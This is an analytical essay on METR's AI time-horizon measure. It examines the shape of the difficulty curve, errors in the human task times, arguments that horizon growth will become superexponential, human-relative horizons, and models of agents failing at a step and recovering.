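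A flexible curve can always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so a fair test uses data left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using models fitted to the other four. They used four scores, two for predicted success rates and two for the 50% and 80% horizons, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. Fitting a Rasch model first and a spline afterward did nearly as well, which is reassuring because the Rasch abilities and difficulties are estimated without human times.

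The improvement comes mostly from systems with middling horizons, especially six with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same success curves.

The estimated D rises in a nearly straight line below two minutes and above 30 minutes, but is nearly flat in between. On average, the half-hour tasks in METR's suite are hardly more difficult for AI systems than the two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

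The doubling-time equation shows how the flat stretch affects the horizon trend. Suppose ability rises by 1.8 logits a year and D has a slope of 0.6 outside the flat stretch and 0.1 inside it (the 0.1 is invented). The horizon then doubles every four months outside the stretch and every 0.1 / 1.8 years, or 20 days, inside it. At the faster rate, the 3.9 doublings from two to 30 minutes take 2.6 months instead of nearly 16.

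Someone who watched the horizon go from one minute to one hour would see 5.9 doublings in less than 11 months, or one every 1.8 months. Extrapolating that pace would give a badly wrong forecast, because the next doubling would take four months again, even though ability would have grown at the same rate throughout.

METR's chart has no such leap because its method assumes that D is a straight line and so treats ability as the log horizon. Nguyen and Fithian must convert ability to a horizon using the inverse of D, which spreads systems far apart where D is nearly flat. Before that conversion, their ability estimates match METR's log horizons with an R² of 0.996.

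They stress that such a close match wasn't guaranteed. Each system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only about four of the suite's 17 doublings, so assuming a straight line distorted the estimates little. A larger bend would have made the match worse. METR's chart therefore gives forecasters good evidence about how ability changes over time, even at task lengths where it misstates horizons.

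It isn't clear why D is flat there. Human time may be the wrong predictor for tasks of that length, or nothing may predict their difficulty well. Random errors in the human times would smooth out a bend rather than create one, but a systematic error confined to those tasks could create one, as could chance in which tasks METR included.

### Beyond the longest tasks

METR's suite of 228 tasks includes none longer than 30 hours. A working month, 167 hours, is 2.5 doublings longer than that, and a working year is about six. If D keeps a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling beyond 30 hours and ability rises by 1.8 logits a year, frontier models would take ten months to go from a 30-hour horizon to a one-month horizon. They would take less than two months if the slope were 0.1, and 20 months if it were 1.2. These three curves can be identical below 30 hours, so they can fit today's results equally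 well.

Cross-validation doesn't show which is right, because Nguyen and Fithian left out families of tasks rather than a range of task lengths. A model can score well by predicting results on a two-hour task from other tasks of about two hours. A more informative test would be to fit the curve to tasks shorter than four hours and predict the results on longer ones. Even success on that test would only support extrapolating over three doublings.

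The evidence is already thin for tasks well under 30 hours. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and does not take the central estimate of about 12 hours literally.

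A handful of tasks can change such an estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Most other systems' horizons changed by 5–10%. The main cause of the drop for Opus 4.6 was a group of five AI research tasks, on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how noisy the results are with so few long tasks.

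In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster needs longer tasks to see whether D bends. But the human completion times for the added tasks are estimates, and errors in them could create a false bend or hide a real one.

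### Errors in the human times

An error in the estimate of how long a task takes humans moves that task's point sideways on the plot of difficulty against duration. An error that is the same at every task length shifts the whole curve without changing its slope or the doubling time, but one that grows with task length stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally, which changes its slope.

The table shows what the true doubling time would be if the measured one were four months, for errors of up to 2.3-fold, which is roughly the usual spread between people.

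| Error in recorded human times | True doubling time if long tasks' times are too long | True doubling time if they are too short |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold at every length | 4 months | 4 months |
| Grows evenly to 2.3-fold over a 10,000-fold range of lengths | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| Grows to 2.3-fold between four and 32 hours | 6.7 months | 2.9 months |

A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings. That is about 9% of the 13.3 doublings in a 10,000-fold range, but 40% of the three doublings between four and 32 hours.

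In METR's note on limitations, Thomas Kwa uses the wide range to argue that even errors correlated with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. But he also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so if METR systematically over- or underestimates their length, it could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Both points are right, and Cunningham's matters more for a forecast that extrapolates the recent trend.

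#### Estimated times

For the 29% of tasks without a usable measured time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. In METR's note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry checked such estimates on tasks that people later completed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. The check can't cover tasks that nobody completed, and the estimates for those may well be worse.

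Errors of this size explain part of the scatter that Moss found, since Moss treated the human times as exact. If each timed task had two successful attempts, then by Barry's figures, errors in the human times would account for a little over a fifth of the variance. One standard deviation of real variation in difficulty would then be equivalent to a 3.9-fold change in duration, down from 4.7-fold but still large.

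Random errors in the recorded human times can also bias the horizons of the strongest systems. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too long, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. When Barry capped all human times at eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10–15%. Barry also added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated backward to zero noise. With METR's standard model, this second method cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

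This correction makes little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. Overestimating only the newest systems' horizons makes the trend too steep. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, which is 7.5 doublings below 12 hours. Reducing the 12-hour figure by 36% removes 0.65 of those doublings and lengthens the average doubling time between the two systems by just under 10%. The effect would be larger over a shorter period.

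#### Failed attempts and stronger testers

METR calculates human times from successful attempts only because, as Kwa explains, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the length of the task. Still, if someone works on a task for six hours and fails, that is some evidence that it takes more than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%, but doubling times stayed within the 10% range mentioned earlier.

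People fail long tasks more often, so leaving out failed attempts could shorten the recorded times of long tasks the most. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that METR gives little weight to its human success rates because its testers had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

Recorded times understate task length most if every tester who failed was a slow worker who gave up. In that case, if 80% of testers succeed and their times vary as much as Barry estimates, a typical tester would need 1.3 times the recorded time. If only 22% succeed, as the fitted human curve implies for 16-hour tasks, a typical tester would need 2.9 times the recorded time. The human success rate falls from 80% to 22% over about seven doublings of recorded time, which would be just over eight doublings of the time a typical tester needs. A measured doubling time of four months would then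 become about three and a half months. Since many failures have other causes, the real error should be smaller.

If METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical tester would need, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The error would be small if tester skill rose gradually with task length, but could be large if it jumped among the longest tasks. It would run opposite to the bias from noise in the long tasks' recorded times, and nobody yet knows which is larger.

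### Domains where duration barely predicts success

Kwa reports that time horizons are similar for maths and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because AI systems perceive images poorly. This gap doesn't have to affect the doubling time. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, or three to four logits if difficulty rises by 0.6 logits per doubling of task length. If poor perception adds that much difficulty at every task length, D moves up without changing shape, and visual tasks are about two years behind when ability rises by 1.8 logits a year.

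A nearly flat D is a bigger problem. In its 2025 study of other domains, METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether horizons were a sound measure there. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues (2026) found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid jobs, although price should be a decent guide to the hours involved. Kwa's note for METR offers no explanation.

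Suppose each doubling of task length adds only 0.05 logits of difficulty. A system with a one-minute horizon then succeeds at 50% of one-minute tasks and 36% of 40-hour tasks. After a gain of 0.56 logits, which takes less than four months at 1.8 logits a year, it succeeds at 64% of the one-minute tasks and 50% of the 40-hour tasks. Its horizon has grown 2,400-fold, but its success rate has risen by only about 14 percentage points at both lengths. Likewise, an error of 0.2 logits in the estimate of ability, θ, makes the horizon wrong by a factor of 16.

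Errors in the human completion times can also flatten the curve. A critic replying to readers at Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that many of the times in METR's comparison of domains are annotators' guesses. Errors in these guesses flatten the curve most when the tasks are of similar length. If a benchmark's tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 15 minutes to four hours, and the guesses were as noisy as METR's estimates, the fitted slope would be only 37% of the true one. A doubling time of six months would then appear to be just over two months. With tasks spread over a 10,000-fold range, the same noise would lower the slope by only about 13%.

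Weak discrimination also makes horizons vague. In the *BRIDGE* data, discrimination was 3.92 for METR's tasks but only 1.10 for GDPval, so success on GDPval changed much more gradually with estimated task length. The grading may explain some of this difference, since the language model that judged the work had no expert answers to compare it with.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting ability itself when the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. They also think a different measure of tasks might work better in some domains, such as robotics.

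## Testing the claim that agency skills make each doubling easier

METR's 228 tasks take people up to 30 hours, and the human times for the longer tasks it has added since are estimates. People who expect D to flatten beyond that range therefore argue from what long tasks involve. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, did so in March 2025 in response to METR's first time horizon paper. He expected each doubling to take less time than the last, arguing that an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and that long tasks need few skills that shorter tasks don't.

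### An infinite horizon by definition

Kokotajlo considered an AI system that almost always completes tasks that take professionals ten years. He thought it absurd that this system might still fail at 160-year tasks, and that developers might need two more years to get through the four doublings in between. At some point, AI systems will do tasks of any length as well as people do, but an exponential trend always gives a finite time horizon.

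Kwa and colleagues make the same argument in their paper but don't base a forecast on it. One of them explained that such a forecast would depend heavily on prior beliefs, such as whether doublings speed up by 10% or 20% each time.

The argument doesn't specify how the horizon reaches its endpoint. The horizon could keep doubling every four months for years and then jump. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model that allows for such a jump. Kokotajlo works on the model with Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 author. Since nobody would know the date of the jump in advance, the probability that it has happened by a given date still rises fairly smoothly over time. Lifland thinks horizons could conceivably grow almost exponentially until just before they become infinite, but he expects the speed-up to show earlier.

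When a reader asked for an argument beyond intuition, Kokotajlo cited the idea of a "t-AGI" from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Kokotajlo described this as an AI system that can do basically everything professionals can do in time t or less, just as well and more cheaply. A system that matches professionals at everything is a t-AGI for every t, so its horizon is infinite by definition. But Kokotajlo conceded that METR defines horizons differently. If a horizon is the length of task that a system can do at all, horizons could grow smoothly for a billion years without becoming infinite. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo had less faith in the definitional argument and more interest in the one about skills.

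Mistakes are one reason a time horizon might stay finite. As *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out, a task can take people a long time because it requires a difficult idea or because it has many steps. A more capable system can find the difficult idea. But if every step carries even a tiny risk of a mistake that the system can't undo, its success rate falls toward zero as tasks get longer, however clever it is.

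Lifland partly answers this by considering human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. They can make 100 attempts at a task in the time a normal programmer gets for one. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, and they can tell when one has worked, they complete the task 87% of the time. To complete it 80% of the time, they need a chance of about 1.6% per attempt, so their 80% horizon is infinite if the chance never drops below that, however long the task. For programmers who work a million times faster, the minimum is about 1.6 in a million.

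Extra attempts can make the horizon infinite only if the chance of success per attempt stays above some minimum. If that chance keeps falling toward zero as tasks get longer, extra attempts lengthen the horizon but leave it finite. Lifland tentatively guesses that fast programmers would do better as tasks get longer, because good and bad luck have more time to average out.

### Few new skills in long tasks

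Kokotajlo argues that if a system can do tasks up to some length but not beyond it, it must lack some skill that only starts to matter at that length. For example, coding agents in 2025 were bad at knowing which parts of a job were really finished. This skill hardly matters on a one-minute task, but it can decide the outcome of a two-day task.

People have a limited number of skills that AI systems lack. Suppose we plot each of these skills on a logarithmic scale at the task length where it first matters. Kokotajlo expects many skills at short lengths, a fair number at medium lengths and a thin tail that ends at around a few years. On this view, going from one-day to ten-day tasks requires few new skills compared with going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so if AI systems learn skills at a steady rate, the increase from one day to ten days should take less time.

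This fits how Kokotajlo saw AI systems when work on AI 2027 began. Lifland told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that Kokotajlo felt the systems were already very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress over many steps and long periods.

Lifland later described that ability as a loop. Someone with a long project splits it into parts and tries one. If it works, they move on to the next, and if it doesn't, they try again or change the plan. Doing this well takes skill at planning, breaking tasks down, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Over a project of several months, they repeat the loop many times, at scales from the overall plan down to one afternoon's work.

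Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, by contrast, mostly takes specialised knowledge, which may not carry over from one field to another. Every long task uses the same loop, so getting better at it on one project should help with the rest. Lifland therefore expects doublings that depend mostly on the loop to need less progress than those that depend mostly on knowledge.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, goes further and argues that once a system can handle tasks of a certain length, perhaps eight hours, it should be able to split any well-specified project into eight-hour pieces. Its time horizon for such projects would then rise without limit almost at once. But the system would have to succeed at each piece far more than half the time. With a 50% chance on each piece, it would complete a five-piece project only about 3% of the time, unless it could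 detect and repair its failures.

### The density of new skills

The skill argument becomes precise if we measure each skill by the number of logits of ability that a system must gain to acquire it. Let s(x) be the density of skills that first matter at log task length x. A task also requires all the skills that shorter tasks require, so its difficulty is the running total:

D(x) = ∫ s(u) du, from the shortest tasks up to x

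The slope of D is then s(x), and the doubling-time equation becomes

doubling time = s(x) / r

If ability rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially when each doubling requires the same gain in logits, and superexponentially when later doublings require smaller gains. It becomes infinite in finite time only if the gains required for all remaining doublings have a finite sum.

To compare the cases, suppose a system has a 16-hour horizon, the density there is 0.6 logits per doubling, and ability rises by 1.8 logits a year. Let n be the number of doublings beyond 16 hours.

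| Density of new skills | Horizon after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.6 | 45 hours | 128 hours | 362 hours |
| Thins forever: 0.6 / (1 + n/9) | 50 hours | 189 hours | 916 hours |
| Thins to zero: 0.6 × (1 − n/9) | 50 hours | 223 hours | Infinite |

The last row is close to what Kokotajlo describes. Its density reaches zero nine doublings beyond 16 hours, at about four working years, so the total left to learn is half of 0.6 × 9, or 2.7 logits. At 1.8 logits a year, that takes 18 months. After 17 months, the horizon is only 11 months of work. A month later it reaches four years and immediately becomes infinite, because tasks longer than that require nothing new.

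In the middle row, the density never reaches zero. The first n doublings require a total of 5.4 × ln(1 + n/9) logits, which grows without limit as n increases, so the horizon is finite at every date. After three years, the horizon is about 360 working years.

The two thinning densities start at the same level and fall at the same initial rate, so their horizons differ by less than 20% after a year. No existing test could distinguish them. "Few new skills at long durations" describes both, so a forecaster can't infer from that phrase alone whether the horizon will ever become infinite.

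The data on shorter tasks don't show the density of new skills falling steadily as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that half-hour tasks need hardly any skills that two-minute tasks don't, but it climbs again above 30 minutes. A forecaster with no data beyond 30 minutes could have concluded that AI systems were running out of things to learn.

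It is also nearly straight from there on, but this doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's tail. Extending the last row of the table backward gives a density of 0.93 at 30 minutes and 0.6 at 16 hours, a drop of about a third. METR has so few long tasks that the slope between neighbouring groups of tasks is uncertain by more than that. Lifland guesses that doublings start to become much easier at horizons between weeks and months, where there is even less evidence.

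### What the skill argument requires

Growth in time horizons will speed up in this way only if AI systems keep learning at a constant rate and each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last, including at lengths that nobody has tested.

The density of new skills is measured on a logarithmic scale of task length, so the comparison has to be between equal ratios, such as one to ten hours and one to ten years. The tenth day of a project probably needs few skills that the first nine didn't, but this would be true even if the density were constant, since the number of new skills per extra hour would still be inversely proportional to task length. Kokotajlo's examples compare equal ratios. Another forecaster makes a similar comparison, saying that staying coherent for a month, a year and ten years seem like extremely similar skills that AI systems will learn in quick succession.

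#### Skills come in degrees

Some readers objected that AI systems gain skills gradually. Their planning ability, for example, might rise from 50% of the human level to 60%, and eventually continue past 100%. Kokotajlo agreed that many skills come in degrees but didn't think this changed the analysis much.

In the equation, the density s(x) can represent improvements in old skills as well as entirely new ones. But including improvements weakens the reason for expecting s(x) to decline, because planning can always get better, even after an AI has learned every skill it was missing. If going from one-month to ten-month projects takes as much improvement in planning as going from three-day to one-month projects, the density stays constant even though no new skill is needed.

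Working memory might behave like this. One reader suggested that to stay coherent for twice as long, an AI system must either hold twice as much in mind or compress it into a higher level of abstraction. People seem to reach their limits on abstraction at different points, with some getting stuck at algebra and some computer science students getting no further than recursion. Another reader replied that people don't need ten times as much memory for a ten-year project as for a one-year one, so memory can't be a hard limit on long tasks. Human performance shows that a mind can get around the problem, but it doesn't show how much AI systems must improve to do so.

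#### Long-task skills may be harder to learn

If r shrinks along with s(x), the doubling time s(x) / r may not shorten. One reader doubted that AI systems would learn skills at a constant rate, because examples of advanced skills may be exponentially scarcer in the training data and each example of a long task contains more text to process. If each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last but AI systems learn them 10% more slowly, the doubling time stays the same.

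On an ability scale estimated from test results, such a shortage could appear as slower growth in θ or as a steeper D at long durations. Either would cancel some of the speed-up. Kokotajlo treats the pace of learning separately. It could fall as more computing power and data become too expensive, or rise as AI systems speed up AI research. This separation is reasonable in a model, but a forecast of the doubling time needs both the pace of learning and the amount of ability each doubling requires.

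#### Longer tasks may bring new requirements

The loop of planning, trying and correcting is very general. One critic pointed out that it also describes a colony of bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic, and asked how anyone could know that 12- or 48-hour tasks don't require ways of representing the world that the loop leaves out. For example, someone who works on a large codebase for months builds up a memory of where things are and why. Short tasks don't test for this memory, and an AI system that lacks it may plan well but still write a function that already exists under another name.

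Experience with human projects supports Kokotajlo to some extent, because people who can run a one-year project can often run a longer one. But these people have already learned from years of experience, so a density based on their skills may leave out things that every person has and current AI systems don't.

### What counts as a ten-year task

The time a task takes humans becomes a strange measure for very long tasks, because METR averages only successful attempts. David Rein, a co-author of METR's time horizon paper, defended this choice when Filan (2026) interviewed him in *47*, an earlier AXRP episode. He said some testers who failed had never used a particular tool, while others got bored or gave up to look for easier tasks that paid a bonus.

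Leaving out such failures works for tasks of a few hours, but a reader of Kokotajlo's argument offered Fermat's Last Theorem as a counterexample for much longer ones. Andrew Wiles proved it in about seven years, so METR's rule would make it a seven-year task. But many highly skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, and a mathematician couldn't normally prove it in seven years, or even in a lifetime.

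If most ten-year tasks are like this, an AI system with a ten-year 50% horizon succeeds at half of a set of tasks that people usually fail. It may be able to do everything people can, even though its horizon is finite. Kokotajlo accepted the point. Either we define horizons so that they become infinite when AI matches the best people, or some unknown finite horizon is enough to match them.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog tried to estimate that finite horizon. If software engineers work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time on engineering, none of them can complete a task that takes more than ten years. A system that succeeds at 80% of ten-year tasks would then be superhuman, and an exponential trend can reach ten years without accelerating.

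Since people fail long tasks more often, counting only successes also counteracts any flattening of D. Each doubling of recorded time could add more difficulty than the one before. Filan described a related problem to Rein. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Human time doesn't measure that difference in expertise.

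Rein replied that METR partly wants to leave expertise out, because other benchmarks already test it. Time horizons are meant to measure something closer to agency, perhaps something like the number of actions in a task. This makes sense if the expertise a task requires is unrelated to its length. But if only a few exceptional people ever finish the longest tasks, then those tasks require rare expertise, even though Kokotajlo expects few new requirements at those lengths.

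Defining long tasks by what groups of people can do avoids some of this. A 160-year task could be what 160 people achieve in one year, and Ngo has extended the t-AGI idea to systems that beat any group of n people working together for time t. The conversion is inexact because large teams lose time to coordination and some work can't be done in parallel.

### Horizons relative to people

METR's horizon is absolute because it uses a fixed success rate. A human-relative horizon is the task length beyond which people outperform the AI system. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats the human-relative definition as the natural one, meaning that you are better off using the AI system for coding tasks much shorter than the horizon and hiring a person for much longer ones.

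Matching people at every task length doesn't guarantee an AI system an infinite horizon on METR's chart. The success rate of METR's own human testers falls to 50% at 98 minutes, according to the fitted curve in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. An AI system with exactly the same success rates would therefore have an absolute horizon of 98 minutes. Better-motivated testers would have a longer horizon, but it would still be finite unless their success rate leveled off above 50%.

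Kokotajlo models the human-relative version simply, by plotting performance against time spent on a task. The AI system does well immediately but improves slowly, while the person starts lower and improves faster. If the AI system starts ten points ahead and gains half a point per hour while the person gains one, the person catches up after 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 hours. If the AI system's rate then improves by 0.1 points per hour each year, the catch-up time rises to 25, 33, 50 and 100 hours over the next four years, and in the fifth year the person never catches up.

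The physicist on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the vertical axis has no natural units, so straight lines on it mean little. AI performance also tends to rise with the logarithm of the computing power spent on a problem and then level off, which would eventually stop the system from keeping pace with a person.

Success rates give the vertical axis definite units. Give the AI system and people one logistic curve each, with x as the base-2 logarithm of human time in minutes:

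AI: logit(p) = θ − βx

People: logit(p) = θ_H − β_H x

The curves cross at

x = (θ − θ_H) / (β − β_H)

If the slopes stay fixed and θ rises steadily, the crossing point also has a constant doubling time, equal to (β − β_H) / r. For an AI slope of 0.6, a human slope of 0.38 and growth of 1.8 logits a year, that is about a month and a half, compared with four months for the absolute horizon of the same systems. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports corresponding figures of 1.9 and 6.8 months from METR's data, a ratio of 3.6. Fixed slopes of 0.6 and 0.38 would already give a ratio of 2.7, so much of the faster growth comes from replacing a fixed success rate with one that declines.

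The crossing point diverges as the AI slope falls toward the human slope. In the made-up series below, the absolute horizon doubles with each new system, and human performance follows METR's fitted curve.

| AI system's 50% horizon | AI slope | Length at which people overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.50 | 68 hours |
| 8 hours | 0.45 | 22 working years |
| 16 hours | 0.40 | Far longer than the age of the universe |
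| 32 hours | 0.38 | Never |

If these systems came out at equal intervals, METR's chart would show a perfectly ordinary exponential trend.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 444 billion minutes arises in the same way, because the formula divides by a difference in slopes of only about 0.02. Claude was slightly worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at very short tasks. At 444 billion minutes, Claude and the human testers both have fitted success rates of about five in a million. An enormous human-relative horizon can therefore mean that the AI system and people both fail almost every time, rather than that the system can complete centuries-long projects.

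The essay also compares an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. After a penalty for its extra parameter, the hyperbola gets 99% of the statistical support for human-relative horizons, but only 45% for METR's 50% horizons. The comparison excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its results are sensitive to which systems are included, so they are weak evidence about either trend.

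Kokotajlo's definitional argument is sound for human-relative horizons, provided that AI eventually matches people on tasks of every length. But forecasters can't use it to decide how a trend line fitted to METR's absolute horizons should curve.

### Does a curved scale bring capabilities forward?

The time horizon could become infinite while AI systems improve at their usual pace. Suppose we had rated chess programs by how many seconds per move a grandmaster needed to beat the best one. As one reader of Kokotajlo's argument pointed out, this number would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then jumped to infinity. A true measure of playing strength would not have jumped at that point.

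Lifland seems to accept something like this. He expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, apart from any speed-up when AI automates research. He expects extra curvature in horizons because tasks are measured by human time. In this report's notation, that curvature is in D, not r.

Whether an expected speed-up in time horizon growth should shorten a forecast depends on why the forecaster expects it. Some might have independent evidence, from how AI development works, that long tasks will become easier. Others might reason that AI will one day match people at everything, that an exponential trend can't reach that level, and that the trend must therefore speed up. Because the second group inferred the speed-up from its belief about AI's eventual abilities, it can't also use the speed-up as a reason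 to expect those abilities sooner.

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applied this objection to the model itself, which predicts when AI will automate coding from when the horizon will reach a required length. In an example with four levels of effective compute, X1 to X4, today's systems are at X1. A forecaster expects automated coding at X4, where an exponential horizon would reach the required length. The forecaster then learns that the horizon grows faster than exponentially and will reach that length at X2. If the horizon and the ability to automate coding move together exactly, the forecaster should now expect automated coding at X2. If the faster growth affects only the horizon, the forecast should stay at X4. If the two are partly connected, X3 might be a fair guess.

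Suppose the horizon required to automate coding is ten doublings away. If every doubling takes 0.6 logits, reaching it takes six logits, or 40 months at 1.8 logits a year. If the first doubling takes 0.6 logits and each later one takes 10% fewer than the last, it takes 3.9 logits, or 26 months. A forecaster who chose the required horizon by studying how long coders' tasks are should bring the forecast forward by 14 months. A forecaster who believed that six more logits would automate coding, and used the exponential trend only to express this as a horizon, should keep the date at 40 months and change the required horizon.

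Lifland replied that the requirement should be set on the horizon, because completing very long tasks is direct evidence that a system can automate coding. He also didn't see why another measure, such as how much AI speeds up research, would give a later date. His quick guess was that it would give an earlier one, since people had reported much larger speed-ups from Claude Opus 4.5 than from Sonnet 4.5. The commenter answered that a long horizon is evidence of high general capability, which makes automated coding more likely, but that neither argument for a curved horizon shows that capability itself will arrive sooner. Lifland's reply works if the horizon measures success on the long projects coders actually do, but not if it is measured relative to humans and has risen sharply because two nearly parallel curves now cross at a much longer task length.

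## Deriving the difficulty curve from errors and recovery

Kokotajlo's argument starts from the skills that long tasks require. We can also derive a shape for D from how AI agents fail. If a long task is a chain of steps and an agent can make an error at any of them, the agent's chance of finishing depends on how often it makes errors and how often it recovers from them.

### A chain of equal steps

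Suppose a task has n equal steps and the agent must get every one right. Each step fails with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

where θ is now ability per step, the log-odds of getting a single step right. The agent completes the task with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls to one half at

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + e^(−θ)) ≈ 0.69 e^θ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is 693 steps.

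Adding 0.69 logits to per-step ability, θ, doubles e^θ and so doubles the horizon. If every step takes people the same time, the difficulty curve D therefore rises by 0.69 logits with each doubling of task length, and steady growth in per-step ability gives exponential growth in horizons. For the horizon to double every four months, per-step ability has to rise by about 2.1 logits a year, which cuts the error rate to an eighth each year.

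It doesn't matter how finely we divide the task. If we split each step in two, each with half the error rate, the agent gets through twice as many steps, which in total take people the same time as before.

Per-step ability differs from the ability score in an item response model of whole tasks. Raising per-step ability by one logit raises the agent's log-odds of success on a task at its horizon by about 1.4, because the gain applies at every step. The slope of D near the horizon is therefore 0.96 on the whole-task scale, rather than 0.69. Ability also grows faster on that scale by the same factor, so the doubling time doesn't change.

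*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that slowing progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. For an agent's horizon to double from one step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 percentage points to two, but in logits it stays between 0.7 and 0.9.

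The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, is told which word to look up next, and keeps a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's earlier turns, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, but for models that do, long tasks are harder than the formula implies.

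### Half-lives and the 80% horizon

The hazard rate is the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given no failure so far. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each AI agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time, which, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains the data from Kwa and colleagues well. This is the chain of steps again, with very short steps. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon h. On a task that takes people time t, its chance of success is

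p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32h

or about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap in METR's data is bigger, about a factor of five.

Differences between tasks can account for this because they flatten the success curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 25 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at 42 minutes and 50% at just under three and a half hours, so the ratio is about five. Each half-life is a factor of five from their geometric mean, close to the 4.7-fold spread that Moss found in METR's data.

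These differences don't affect the doubling time as long as they stay the same. If the agent's successor has half the hazard rate on every task, the half-lives double to 2 and 50 hours, and both horizons double too.

### What recovery does to the trend

So far we have assumed that every error is fatal, but real agents fix many of their errors. Let u be the share of errors that an agent never recovers from. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then qu, and the 50% horizon is about 0.69 e^θ / u steps.

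An agent that recovers from half its errors has twice the horizon of one that recovers from none. If that share never changes, though, the doubling time is the same for both. Recovery speeds up growth only while it is improving. If the unrecovered share falls as e^(−kθ), the horizon is

n ≈ 0.69 e^((1 + k)θ)

and each doubling takes 0.69 / (1 + k) logits. With k = 0.5, that is 0.46 logits, so the doubling time is a third shorter than without recovery. Growth is still exponential.

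The table compares this with two other ways recovery could improve. Per-step ability rises by 0.69 logits with each row, which halves the error rate. If recovery switches on, the unrecovered share is 100% in the first two rows, 50% in the third and 10% in the last three. If recovery becomes perfect, the share falls from 100% to zero in steps of 20 points.

| Error rate per step | No recovery | Unrecovered share falls as e^(−0.5θ) | Recovery switches on | Recovery becomes perfect |
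|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 steps | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 1% | 69 | 98 | 69 | 86 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 277 | 277 | 231 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 784 | 2,772 | 693 |
| 0.125% | 554 | 2,218 | 5,545 | 2,772 |
| 0.0625% | 1,109 | 6,273 | 11,090 | Infinite |

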